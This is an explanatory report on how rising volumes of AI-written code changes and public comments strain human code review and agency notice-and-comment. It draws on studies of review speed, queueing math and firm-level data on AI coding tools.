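# Human Review When AI Multiplies the Number and Size of Changes

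## What review is for and why volume strains it

In code review, someone other than the author checks a change to a program before it takes effect. US government agencies do something comparable when they propose a regulation and read the public's comments on it. Both practices developed when writing a code change or a public comment took real effort. AI systems can now produce either in minutes, sometimes with no human involvement after the first instruction, while the number of people able to read them grows slowly.

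### From proposal to merge

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also holds every earlier version. Anyone who wants to change the code makes a separate copy (a "branch", or often a "fork" for outsiders), edits it and opens a pull request. This submits the proposed change for someone else to check before the project merges it, or accepts it into the shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the process on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to). Reviewers see the altered lines and comment on them, and automated checks run tests and scan for security problems. The author replies and revises, and someone merges the change once it has the required approvals and passes the required checks.

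Companies run much the same cycle with internal tools. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google, where one approving reviewer usually suffices and more than 80% of changes need at most one round of comments and fixes. The paper uses logs of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016, so it gives a useful picture of review before AI wrote code. The median change altered 24 lines. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and, in a separate five-week sample, spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. Half of all changes completed the whole process in under four hours.

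Review used to take more work. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal inspection process in which several people met and went through code line by line. *The End of Code Review* (2026) puts the effort this took at up to 3% of a project's total. Teams later stopped holding the meetings but still read the code.

### What people want from review

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft around 2012. Finding defects was the most common top reason for reviewing code, chosen by 44%, followed by making code cleaner and more readable, at 39%. But when the researchers sorted 570 actual review comments by subject, only 14% concerned defects. Most of those were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and six were about high-level defects.

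*The End of Code Review* uses this result and a later Microsoft study to argue that human inspection rarely catches deep faults, that its main value lies elsewhere, and that coding agents now supersede it. The share of comments is weak evidence for these claims. Catching one serious fault early can justify many remarks about variable names, and a tally of comments cannot give a detection rate (the chance that a reviewer notices a fault that is present) because nobody knows how many faults the reviewers missed. Some evidence also supports human review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite earlier research that links software quality after release to reviewers' expertise and to review coverage, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed. That link is a correlation, and careful teams may simply be good at both reviewing and writing software.

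Bacchelli and Bird show that review so often stays shallow because understanding the change takes up most of the time. About 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and they rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding. So finding defects is plausibly the first thing a hurried reviewer drops, though they can still comment on formatting.

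Reviewers also decide whether a project should accept the change at all. A correct pull request can still duplicate someone else's work or take the software in a direction its owners have rejected. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found both among the common reasons why outsiders' pull requests fail. Passing tests doesn't show that a change is wanted, and deciding whether it is may be taking up more of reviewers' time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company, and 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

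Review also spreads knowledge of the code. The early Google employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person would know each part of the code. Finding bugs was a secondary benefit. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change, only two said that the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 called code review valuable.

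Finally, review makes a second person answerable for a change by putting their name on it. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the code in secret. It is unusually easy to appear to meet this purpose, because a silent approval, meaning a human approval with no written comment, records the reviewer's name whether or not they could explain the change.

### Notice and comment

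US agencies make most binding regulations through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, which it collects in a public file called a docket. It then issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* requires the agency to do this after "consideration of the relevant matter presented".

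The statute contains no explicit duty to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how the courts added one. For decades judges treated silence on an important objection as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly, and in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court described responding to significant comments as part of the procedure itself. Levin justifies the duty on practical grounds, because having to write an answer helps ensure that the agency really considers the comments and shows courts and the public why it decided as it did. Code review has no equivalent duty, so a reviewer can approve a change without leaving any record of having thought about it.

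The procedure gathers information and arguments, although campaigns often treat it as a vote. According to *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), agencies respond particularly to data and analyses they did not already have, and a final rule rarely differs drastically from the proposal. Levin also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who argues that officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants, so the process cannot put ordinary citizens on an equal footing.

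Agencies can sometimes skip notice and comment, for instance when they find "good cause" to think it impracticable or unnecessary. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes a broad expansion of such exceptions. It cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count in which about 31% of final rules from late January to July 2025 skipped the procedure. An agency that finds comments burdensome can therefore sometimes avoid them, but it risks having a court later throw out the rule.

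### Thousands of decisions or one

Volume affects the two kinds of review differently. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 9,600 are copies of four letters. Its staff have 404 distinct texts to read and one rule to write. A software project that receives 10,000 pull requests must decide on each one separately.

Merging repeated points is an accepted practice in rulemaking. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies have software to group identical or near-identical comments, and suggested that they might post one representative copy online. It attached the conditions that the agency still count the copies in its reported total and explain how people can confirm that their comment arrived. ACUS took no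 position on whether the count should influence the decision.

If two pull requests fix the same bug, a reviewer has to compare them, pick one and close the other, which may take longer than reading either alone. Accepted changes also interact. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues about a team that had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so nobody could know what merging any one of them would do.

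Courts expect agencies to show that they considered and answered every public comment that raises a significant issue, so overlooking one comment out of 10,000 can endanger the whole rule. In code review, missing a fault usually lets in only the change that contains it, although the damage can spread much further.

The two categories overlap somewhat. Bug reports belong to software, but they are rather like comments because twenty reports of one flaw lead to one repair.

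### Cheaper to write, still slow to read

Until recently the effort of writing a plausible change did some of the reviewers' work for them. It demanded knowledge of the project and hours of labour, and few people would spend those on a whim. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, argue that AI tools weaken this limit while the labour of maintaining a project stays as scarce as before. (The title likens the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with requests until it stops responding.)

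They tested the idea on 294 popular open-source repositories by projecting the 2023 and 2024 trend into 2025 and comparing the projection with what happened. There were 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week across the sample. For people who contributed to a repository only once, the share of pull requests merged was 18% below the projection, at about four in ten instead of about half.

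These numbers are less dramatic than the title. An extra 520 a week averages fewer than two per repository, though the load was uneven. At Kibana, a large data-visualisation project, the weekly average rose from 364 to 545. Almost all of the extra came from regular contributors, about 497 a week against 25 from one-time contributors, which does not fit the popular picture of strangers flooding projects very well. The study has no comparison group, so it counts the effect of anything else that changed in 2025 as an effect of AI. The researchers also removed accounts labelled as bots, which would hide some autonomous agents. The data end in December 2025.

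The effort needed to write a change limited how many were submitted, and it also helped reviewers judge the author. Rahman and colleagues draw on signalling theory, an account of how people judge hidden qualities from visible cues. A clear description and a set of tests used to suggest that someone understood the change and would look after it. An AI system can now produce both, so reviewers may no longer be able to infer effort, understanding or ownership from the code. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues could once tell from the mistakes in a patch what had confused its author, but said that "now these gaps are smeared by LLM".

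Reviewers relied on such cues to save time. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees used to review code from authors with a good record less strictly, but now feels that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's code. A survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues suggests that AI authorship alone does not lead reviewers to reject a change. Reviewers want a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence that it works and a person who will answer questions. They have to reconstruct whatever is missing.

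Reading has not sped up to match the growing volume of changes. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Public comments began to take less effort to submit before AI. Form-letter campaigns, which organise many people to submit the same or nearly the same comment, already required little more than a click from each participant. AI mostly adds variety, since software can word every copy differently, and simple matching then no longer finds the copies.

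### More items, larger items, unread items

Too many reviews, oversized changes, and authors who cannot explain or justify their own changes strain reviewers in different ways. Newman and colleagues asked about all three in a survey in July and August 2026. Of those who answered, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Similarly, 60% said oversized changes had become more common, and 13% said less common. For authors who could not explain or justify their own change, 49% said more common and 26% said less common. More respondents reported worsening than improvement on all three questions, though these are perceptions at one company with a response rate of about 9%, and the last two comparisons rest on roughly 240 to 320 answers each.

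More changes mean a longer review queue and more switching between subjects, even if every change is small and good. Adding reviewers or review hours helps directly.

Larger items strain a reviewer's attention within a single review. At Google, the average number of comments rose with the size of a change and peaked at 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines. Sadowski and colleagues also cite studies in which useful comments became rarer and delays longer as changes grew. An author can split a big change into small ones, but then reviewers have more changes to review. Rulemaking has both problems. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send enormous ones, apparently to fill the record with material for a later lawsuit.

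The hardest changes to review may be those their authors have not read. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that autonomous agents now open pull requests on their own, so there may be no human author to ask. A human author may also be unable to explain the change. One developer told Newman and colleagues about asking authors why they had done something and hearing that the AI did it and they left it like that. Another had tried to coach an author's AI through a correction while the author merely passed messages along. The reviewer is then the first person to read the change and has to do the author's checking as well, but more hours of review do not supply the missing reason for it.

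This third pressure is weaker for agencies than for software projects, which need someone to repair a merged change when it breaks. An agency can use sound data in a comment whoever or whatever wrote it, and needs nothing further from the author. Comments can still carry the names of people who never saw them, and ACUS warns that false attribution can mislead an agency, especially when the supposed writer claims first-hand knowledge.

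## Working out how much reviewers can handle

Review capacity is the number of changes a group of reviewers can check in a given time at a stated level of care. Reviewers' hours are fairly easy to count, but their level of care is hard to measure, because they can get through almost any number of changes by reading each one less closely, and the project's records may look the same afterwards. So an estimate of capacity has to start from how fast people can read code and still notice its problems.

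### How fast people can read and still find faults

The best-known figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months, ending in May 2006. Smart Bear, which made the review tool they used, ran the study and collected data on 2,500 reviews. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear reported that the number of faults reviewers found per thousand lines dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. It advised reviewing about 200 lines at once and never more than 400, at under 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

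Conley discusses the longer chapter behind that summary in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. Smart Bear did not fully trust the faults logged in its tool, so it read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. It counted as a fault any change that would not have happened without the review. Even by this generous definition, 61% of the reviews found no faults. Reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases.

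The exact limits deserve less trust than they usually get. Smart Bear was selling the tool and had no comparison group. The measure is also a problem. The chapter reports that reviewers found a roughly steady number of faults per hour (around 15, and under 20 in 94% of reviews) whatever the size of the change. If so, faults per line must fall as lines per hour rise, and the chart would slope downwards even if nothing special happened at 450 lines an hour. Finding more faults could also cause slower reviewing, since each one takes time to write up. The steady hourly rate is probably the more useful result, because it suggests that the number of faults reviewers find depends mostly on how long they spend reading.

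*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) had better controls. The researchers analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written under the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log their work and review their own code. Review speed affected the share of faults that programmers removed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, programmers caught more than half of the faults in their code. However, they had just written that code, which made it easier to review than a colleague's.

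The clearest numbers on reviewing a colleague's code come from an experiment. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change of five short files without telling them it contained two planted faults. One was a discount rule that skipped a membership level, and the other was a missing statement that doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. About half of the participants found each fault (52 and 50 people) and 30 found neither, even though the change was within Smart Bear's outer limit and nobody hurried the reviewers.

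The experiment tested the effect of file order. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most people start at the top. When the file with the discount fault came first, 34 of 56 people found the fault, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. The difference for the shipping fault was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet most said afterwards that position had made no difference to them.

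Reviewers pay less attention to each file when a change contains more of them. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and found that each extra file cut the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% over ten extra files. A file's position had only a small effect on later faults. Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes, lower than those with two or three. This is weak evidence against the usual advice to keep changes small, because the study counts a file as faulty if the next pull request to touch it altered it as part of a fix, a crude measure that labels 57% of all files faulty. The researchers warn against aiming for ten files.

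### Coverage, comments and workload

Hardly anyone records how long a reviewer spent reading, so studies of working projects rely on traces such as approvals and comments. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) compared the components of three open-source systems and counted the faults developers fixed in the six months after each release. Components with higher review coverage tended to have fewer faults, but coverage added real explanatory power in only two of the four releases. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, 222 of the 254 components with later faults had a review on record for every change.

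The researchers then looked only at components with full coverage, to see whether the kind of review mattered. Components where reviewers approved more changes without discussion had more faults afterwards, in all three releases with enough data. In the Qt releases, the model predicted at least two later faults in a typical component once more than 71% of its changes were approved without discussion. Approving changes at over 200 lines an hour predicted faults in only one release. A project can therefore have full coverage even if its reviewers approve most changes without discussion, and on this evidence, relying on the coverage figure alone would lead it to underestimate its risk of faults.

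*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examines workload. The researchers took 28,127 reviews from one year at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and traced later fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faulty lines. They estimated that 54% of the reviews had missed a fault. This is probably too high, because Mozilla's tracker did not separate repairs from requests for new features, so the researchers had to count both as fixes.

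Reviewers with longer queues missed more faults. The effect was statistically clear but small, with a coefficient of 0.017 for queue length against 0.102 for the size of the change, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Assuming natural logarithms, doubling a reviewer's queue was associated with about one percentage point more missed faults, and doubling the size of the change with about seven.

This is evidence that a long queue does not automatically mean bad reviews. One possible explanation is that busy reviewers at Mozilla let requests wait and then read them at roughly their normal pace, so the damage would show up as delay. The data also come from ordinary variation between reviewers in 2013, so they are little help in predicting what happens in a year when everyone's queue doubles and managers want it cleared.

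### What happened when patent examiners got less time

All the evidence from real projects so far is correlational. The best evidence that lack of time itself changes decisions comes from the US Patent Office.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows individual patent examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. An examiner who rises a pay grade gets roughly 10 to 15% less time for each application. Several features of the system help to isolate the effect of time. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners are not just getting easier cases. Some pay rises leave the time allowance unchanged, which lets the researchers separate the effect of less time from the effect of being promoted. Promotions also do not come at fixed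 points in an examiner's years of service.

From the lowest examiner grade studied to the highest, the time allowance fell by about half and the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner must piece together several earlier documents. Inventors whose US patents came from these examiners were less likely to win the same patent in Europe or Japan, where offices spend more on each application, so the extra grants were probably of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, a later study of drug patents by the same researchers, also links tight time limits to poor grants.

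Hurried code reviewers are likely to err towards approval, as hurried patent examiners do. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot write down a reason to refuse must grant it. Code review has no such law, and a pull request that nobody opens stays unmerged. But once a reviewer has opened it, approving takes one click, while objecting means finding a problem, explaining it and probably reading the next version too. We don't know how large the effect would be in code review, since an examiner spends about 19 hours on an application and a code reviewer often has minutes.

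### Why reviewers miss rare faults more often

People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

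Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who almost never see a target demand stronger evidence before saying that one is there, so false alarms fall along with correct detections. They also stop searching sooner when they have found nothing. In laboratory tasks, some misses come from haste, and people who get a chance to correct their last answer often do.

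Applying this to code review is an extrapolation, because reading code differs from scanning a picture, but it seems plausible. Suppose one change in 500 contains a serious security hole. A reviewer who handles 20 changes a week will meet one about every 25 weeks, and each uneventful review in between reinforces the habit of stopping early. The detection rate for ordinary planted faults is 50%, but it may be far lower for the faults that do the most harm.

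### Whether the figures hold for AI-written code

Nearly all of these measurements involve people reading code that other people wrote. AI-written code could differ in three ways, some of which could make it easier to review and others harder.

AI-generated code may be easier to read. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes it as more concise and uniform, with heavy reuse of familiar patterns. Reviewers might safely read such code faster, or they might skim it because it looks right.

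AI-written code may also have different kinds of faults. The same study found systematic differences in the kinds of defect, which depended on the programming language. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs overall in AI-written solutions, but on competition-level problems these sometimes had critical structural flaws that the human solutions lacked. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the defect counts are of little use. The pattern still matters because the low-prevalence effect would lead reviewers to misjudge code that has fewer faults but a few severe ones.

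In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors had annotated their code for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found almost no faults in those changes. Smart Bear concluded that writing the notes had made authors catch their own mistakes, but Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less careful. If an AI system writes the notes and the author never reads them, the notes won't help the author catch mistakes, but they may still make reviewers less careful.

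No experiment like the one by Fregnan and colleagues has yet compared detection rates for human-written and AI-written code at a controlled pace. The survey by Newman and colleagues can't replace that experiment, but 71% of developers in it said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. If that is right, lines per hour may be becoming a less useful measure of review work, because judging whether a change should exist can take as long for 20 lines as for 200. Until someone runs the experiment, 200 to 500 lines an hour is a reasonable planning range for careful reading, though a team should check it against its own reviewers.

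### Utilisation and waiting

Utilisation is the review hours that arriving work needs, divided by the review hours available:

u = (changes per week × hours per change) ÷ (reviewers × weekly review hours each)

Above 100%, the backlog grows every week as long as reviewers take the same care. A queue still forms below 100%, because changes arrive in bunches and some take much longer to review than others.

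Little's law states that L = λW, where L is the average number of changes open, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per week, and W is the average number of weeks each stays open. If 400 changes arrive a week and 100 are open on average, the average change stays open for a quarter of a week. The law holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, regardless of the order in which people review the changes.

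It also gives the waiting time in the simplest queue, which has one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary in a particular random way (an exponential distribution). Measure time in units of one average review. A new change finds L others ahead of it on average, including any in progress, and each needs one unit. (With this distribution, a review already under way still has a full average review to go.) The change therefore waits L units and takes one more for its own review, so W = L + 1. In these units the arrival rate is simply u. Little's law then gives L = u(L + 1), and rearranging gives

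average wait = u ÷ (1 − u)

The wait is 1 unit at 50% utilisation, 5 at 83% and 19 at 95%. A reviewer who spends 8 hours a week on reviews, spread over five days, has 96 minutes a day for them. If reviews average 20 minutes, 5 units is about one working day of waiting and 19 units is about four. Moving from 83% to 95% takes only 14% more changes, so a team that has coped for years can fall badly behind after growth that looks modest.

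The formula assumes that every reviewer has a private queue. If any of 20 reviewers could take any change from one shared queue, the same model gives an average wait of about a tenth of the time a review takes when reviewers are busy 83% of the time, and three-quarters of that time when they are busy 95% of the time. Most teams are somewhere in between, since only a few people know each part of the code. Sharing a queue doesn't help a team whose load is above 100%, because changes still arrive faster than the team can review them.

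### When AI doubles the changes

Suppose a team has 20 reviewers who each spend 8 hours a week on review, or 160 hours in all. Eight hours is consistent with the survey by Newman and colleagues, where the median answer was 6 to 10 hours a week. Suppose also that reviewers spend 8 minutes on every change, regardless of size, to open it, read the description and look at the test results, and that they then read at 300 lines an hour.

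At first, 400 changes arrive each week, averaging 60 lines. Each takes 8 minutes plus 12 minutes of reading, for a total of 133 hours, or 83% of the hours the team has. Then the people writing the changes start using AI, and 800 arrive each week, averaging 100 lines. The doubling is realistic, since *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the load per reviewer doubled at the company it studied. The increase in size is an assumption.

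| | Before AI | With AI, same care | With AI, queue cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Lines per change | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Minutes per change | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Total hours needed | 133 | 373 | 160 |
| Utilisation | 83% | 233% | 100% |
| Reading pace (lines per hour) | 300 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Hours spent reading code | 80 | 267 | 53 |

If the reviewers keep to their old standard, they finish about 343 changes a week and the backlog grows by 457. Getting utilisation back to 83% would take 56 reviewers, or more than 22 hours a week from each of the 20. Either kind of growth alone would have overloaded the team, since doubling the number of changes gives 167% and the larger size gives 117%. Splitting each change into two of 50 lines makes the reading easier, but reviewers then spend the 8 minutes twice, and utilisation rises to 300%.

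More likely, the reviewers clear the queue anyway. They then have 12 minutes for each change, but 8 are already committed, so they must read 100 lines in 4 minutes. That is 1,500 lines an hour, five times the old pace. Smart Bear thought that someone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Even at 1,500 lines an hour, the team is at 100% utilisation, with no slack for a busy week. To restore the old 83%, they would have to read 3,000 lines an hour.

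The fixed 8 minutes cause much of the problem. The team now works more hours than before but spends fewer of them reading code, 53 instead of 80, while the weekly total rises from 24,000 lines to 80,000. If the number of faults people find tracks their reading time, as the Cisco data suggest, reviewers will find a third fewer faults in more than three times as much code. A team that used to catch half of the faults would catch about one in ten, and with the same number of faults per line, six times as many would escape. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because reviewers tend to catch the obvious mistakes in the first few minutes and find fewer after that. Still, the number of faults per line would have to fall very steeply to offset the increase in escaped faults.

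### What to count each week

A team can tell whether it is in this position from six numbers: arrivals, size, coverage, substantive reviews, waiting time and hours spent. The first two come from the repository. The median is a good starting measure of size, but the total number of lines matters too, because a few enormous changes can take up a large share of the reading time without moving the median.

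Most teams already track coverage and waiting time, but both can mislead badly. In the last column of the table, every change gets a human review and the backlog never grows, so both measures look good. The share of reviews that are substantive, meaning that a person wrote at least one comment, is more likely to reveal the problem. This measure should exclude bot comments, and it stops being informative once managers set a target for it, because anyone can type a word or two. Teams should measure waiting time from the request to the first human response and report the slowest tenth of changes separately, because an average can hide a group of changes that nobody wants to review.

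The hours reviewers spend on review are the hardest figure to get and the most useful. McIntosh and colleagues had no records of those hours, so they used the time between a change's arrival and its approval, which sets an upper limit on how long anyone can have spent reading. If someone approves a 400-line change six minutes after it arrives, it was reviewed at 4,000 lines an hour or more. This method catches only the most blatant cases, because a change can wait for three days and then get a two-minute glance. A team can get its own values for the 8 minutes and the 300 lines an hour by having a few reviewers time themselves for a week every few months, recording time spent reading code separately from time spent on everything else. Measuring how many faults reviewers catch at that pace is a separate task that requires planting faults in the code.

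## What happened to review in companies that adopted AI coding tools

Companies have responded to far more changes both by letting review queues grow and by checking each change less carefully. The most detailed study of a single company found that human review became less thorough, while the largest study across companies found that it became slower and more demanding. The single company had a far larger increase in changes, and the studies measured different things, which helps explain the different findings.

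### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on their spending on AI tools. He and colleagues tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

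The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers do not seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools, and compared that with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so it could be due to AI or to something else.

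The company also had more people writing code, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, and silent approvals stayed at around half.

It helps to turn these shares back into numbers of changes. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310:

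| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People at the company commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, even though the share of changes they commented on had almost halved. Most of that increase came from having more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. It looks as though each reviewer could do only a fairly fixed number of careful reviews, and most of the additional changes were approved without comments or got no human review.

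Some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading, but the records don't show how many. The study also provides limited evidence about causes. All developers got AI reviewers at around the same time, which left no comparison group inside the company, so the review figures only compare before and after. The timing fits an overload of reviewers, but the elaborate comparison behind the 1.5 figure does not cover review.

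### Why steady reverts are weak evidence of quality

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If thinner review were letting in many more faults, developers might have to undo more changes.

The number of reverted changes can rise even when their share of all changes holds steady or falls. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 of them. If it later merges 3,000 and reverts 60, the share is still 2%, but three times as many faulty changes have reached the product. The increase was smaller at this company, where He and colleagues estimate that a typical developer's reverts rose 1.4 times as AI use grew, while pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8 times. The share of changes reverted fell even though the number rose, and the number probably matters more to customers.

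A revert also depends on someone noticing the fault soon and choosing to undo the change instead of patching it. Reviewers who read less carefully may notice fewer faults, and undoing a change gets harder once other people have built on it. Some of the problems reviewers worry about, such as duplicated logic or code that nobody understands, rarely lead to a revert.

The researchers also checked whether authors had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of merging a change that the company had labelled as AI-written, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were mostly busier. The researchers had no data on which files each fix touched, so they couldn't tell whether it repaired the earlier change. Authors opened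 a bug fix within a week of nearly half of all changes, so a moderate rise in faults could easily go undetected.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right. The evidence is also compatible with a slow decline, with AI reviewers catching the faults that people used to catch, or with the human reviews that disappeared never having caught much.

### Hundreds of firms where review slowed down

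In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, economists Chen and Stratton (2026) use data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They compare firms that adopted AI coding agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This gives them a comparison group for review, which the study of one company lacked.

They have revised the paper several times, and the results have moved. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, sets out the figures from the version of 14 November, which differ from those of 4 August:

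| After firms adopted AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues (finished pieces of work) | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The larger estimates do not show that the effect of AI grew between March and August, because both the firms and the period changed. The result for finished work has changed most. In August the economists could rule out an increase of more than 12%, but their November estimate is slightly higher than that. The finding about review appears in both versions.

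In the November version, the time between submitting a pull request and getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once started. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. The economists estimate that firms also shifted labour towards review, cutting labour spent on coding by 22.7% and raising labour spent on review by 43.4%.

At the average firm in the Jellyfish data, review labour per pull request rose by about 6% (growth in labour divided by growth in pull requests, 1.434 ÷ 1.357). At He and colleagues' company, the number of reviewers per pull request fell by about half (1.5 ÷ 3.1). Reviewer counts don't directly measure labour, but the gap is large enough that it probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Unlike that company, the average Jellyfish firm added enough reviewing to keep checking pull requests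 as carefully as before.

Reviews slowed down even though labour kept pace, partly because each change needed more discussion and partly because review work is hard to share out. Someone who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms picked reviewers at random.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. Woodruff takes this as a sign that review is working. In his reading, firms are receiving more code of lower quality, and reviewers are sending the bad parts back. Earlier that week he had argued that most teams rubber-stamp the extra code and ship software that breaks more often, but he withdrew both claims after reading the paper.

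That may concede a little too much. A comparison group makes the bug reports better evidence than the reverts, but someone still has to notice a problem and report it, and the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers the economists interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the firm required senior approval for all such code. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are more disciplined than most.

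### Between written code and released software

If human work later in the process is the bottleneck, the gains from AI should shrink at each step from writing code to shipping a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

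Developers who adopted autocomplete, and then both coding agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of edits) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. How much the output can grow depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what that means. Let X be the code arriving, H the human effort and Y the finished output:

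Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. When X and H both equal 1, output is 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise output only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, and the full model chains several such stages.

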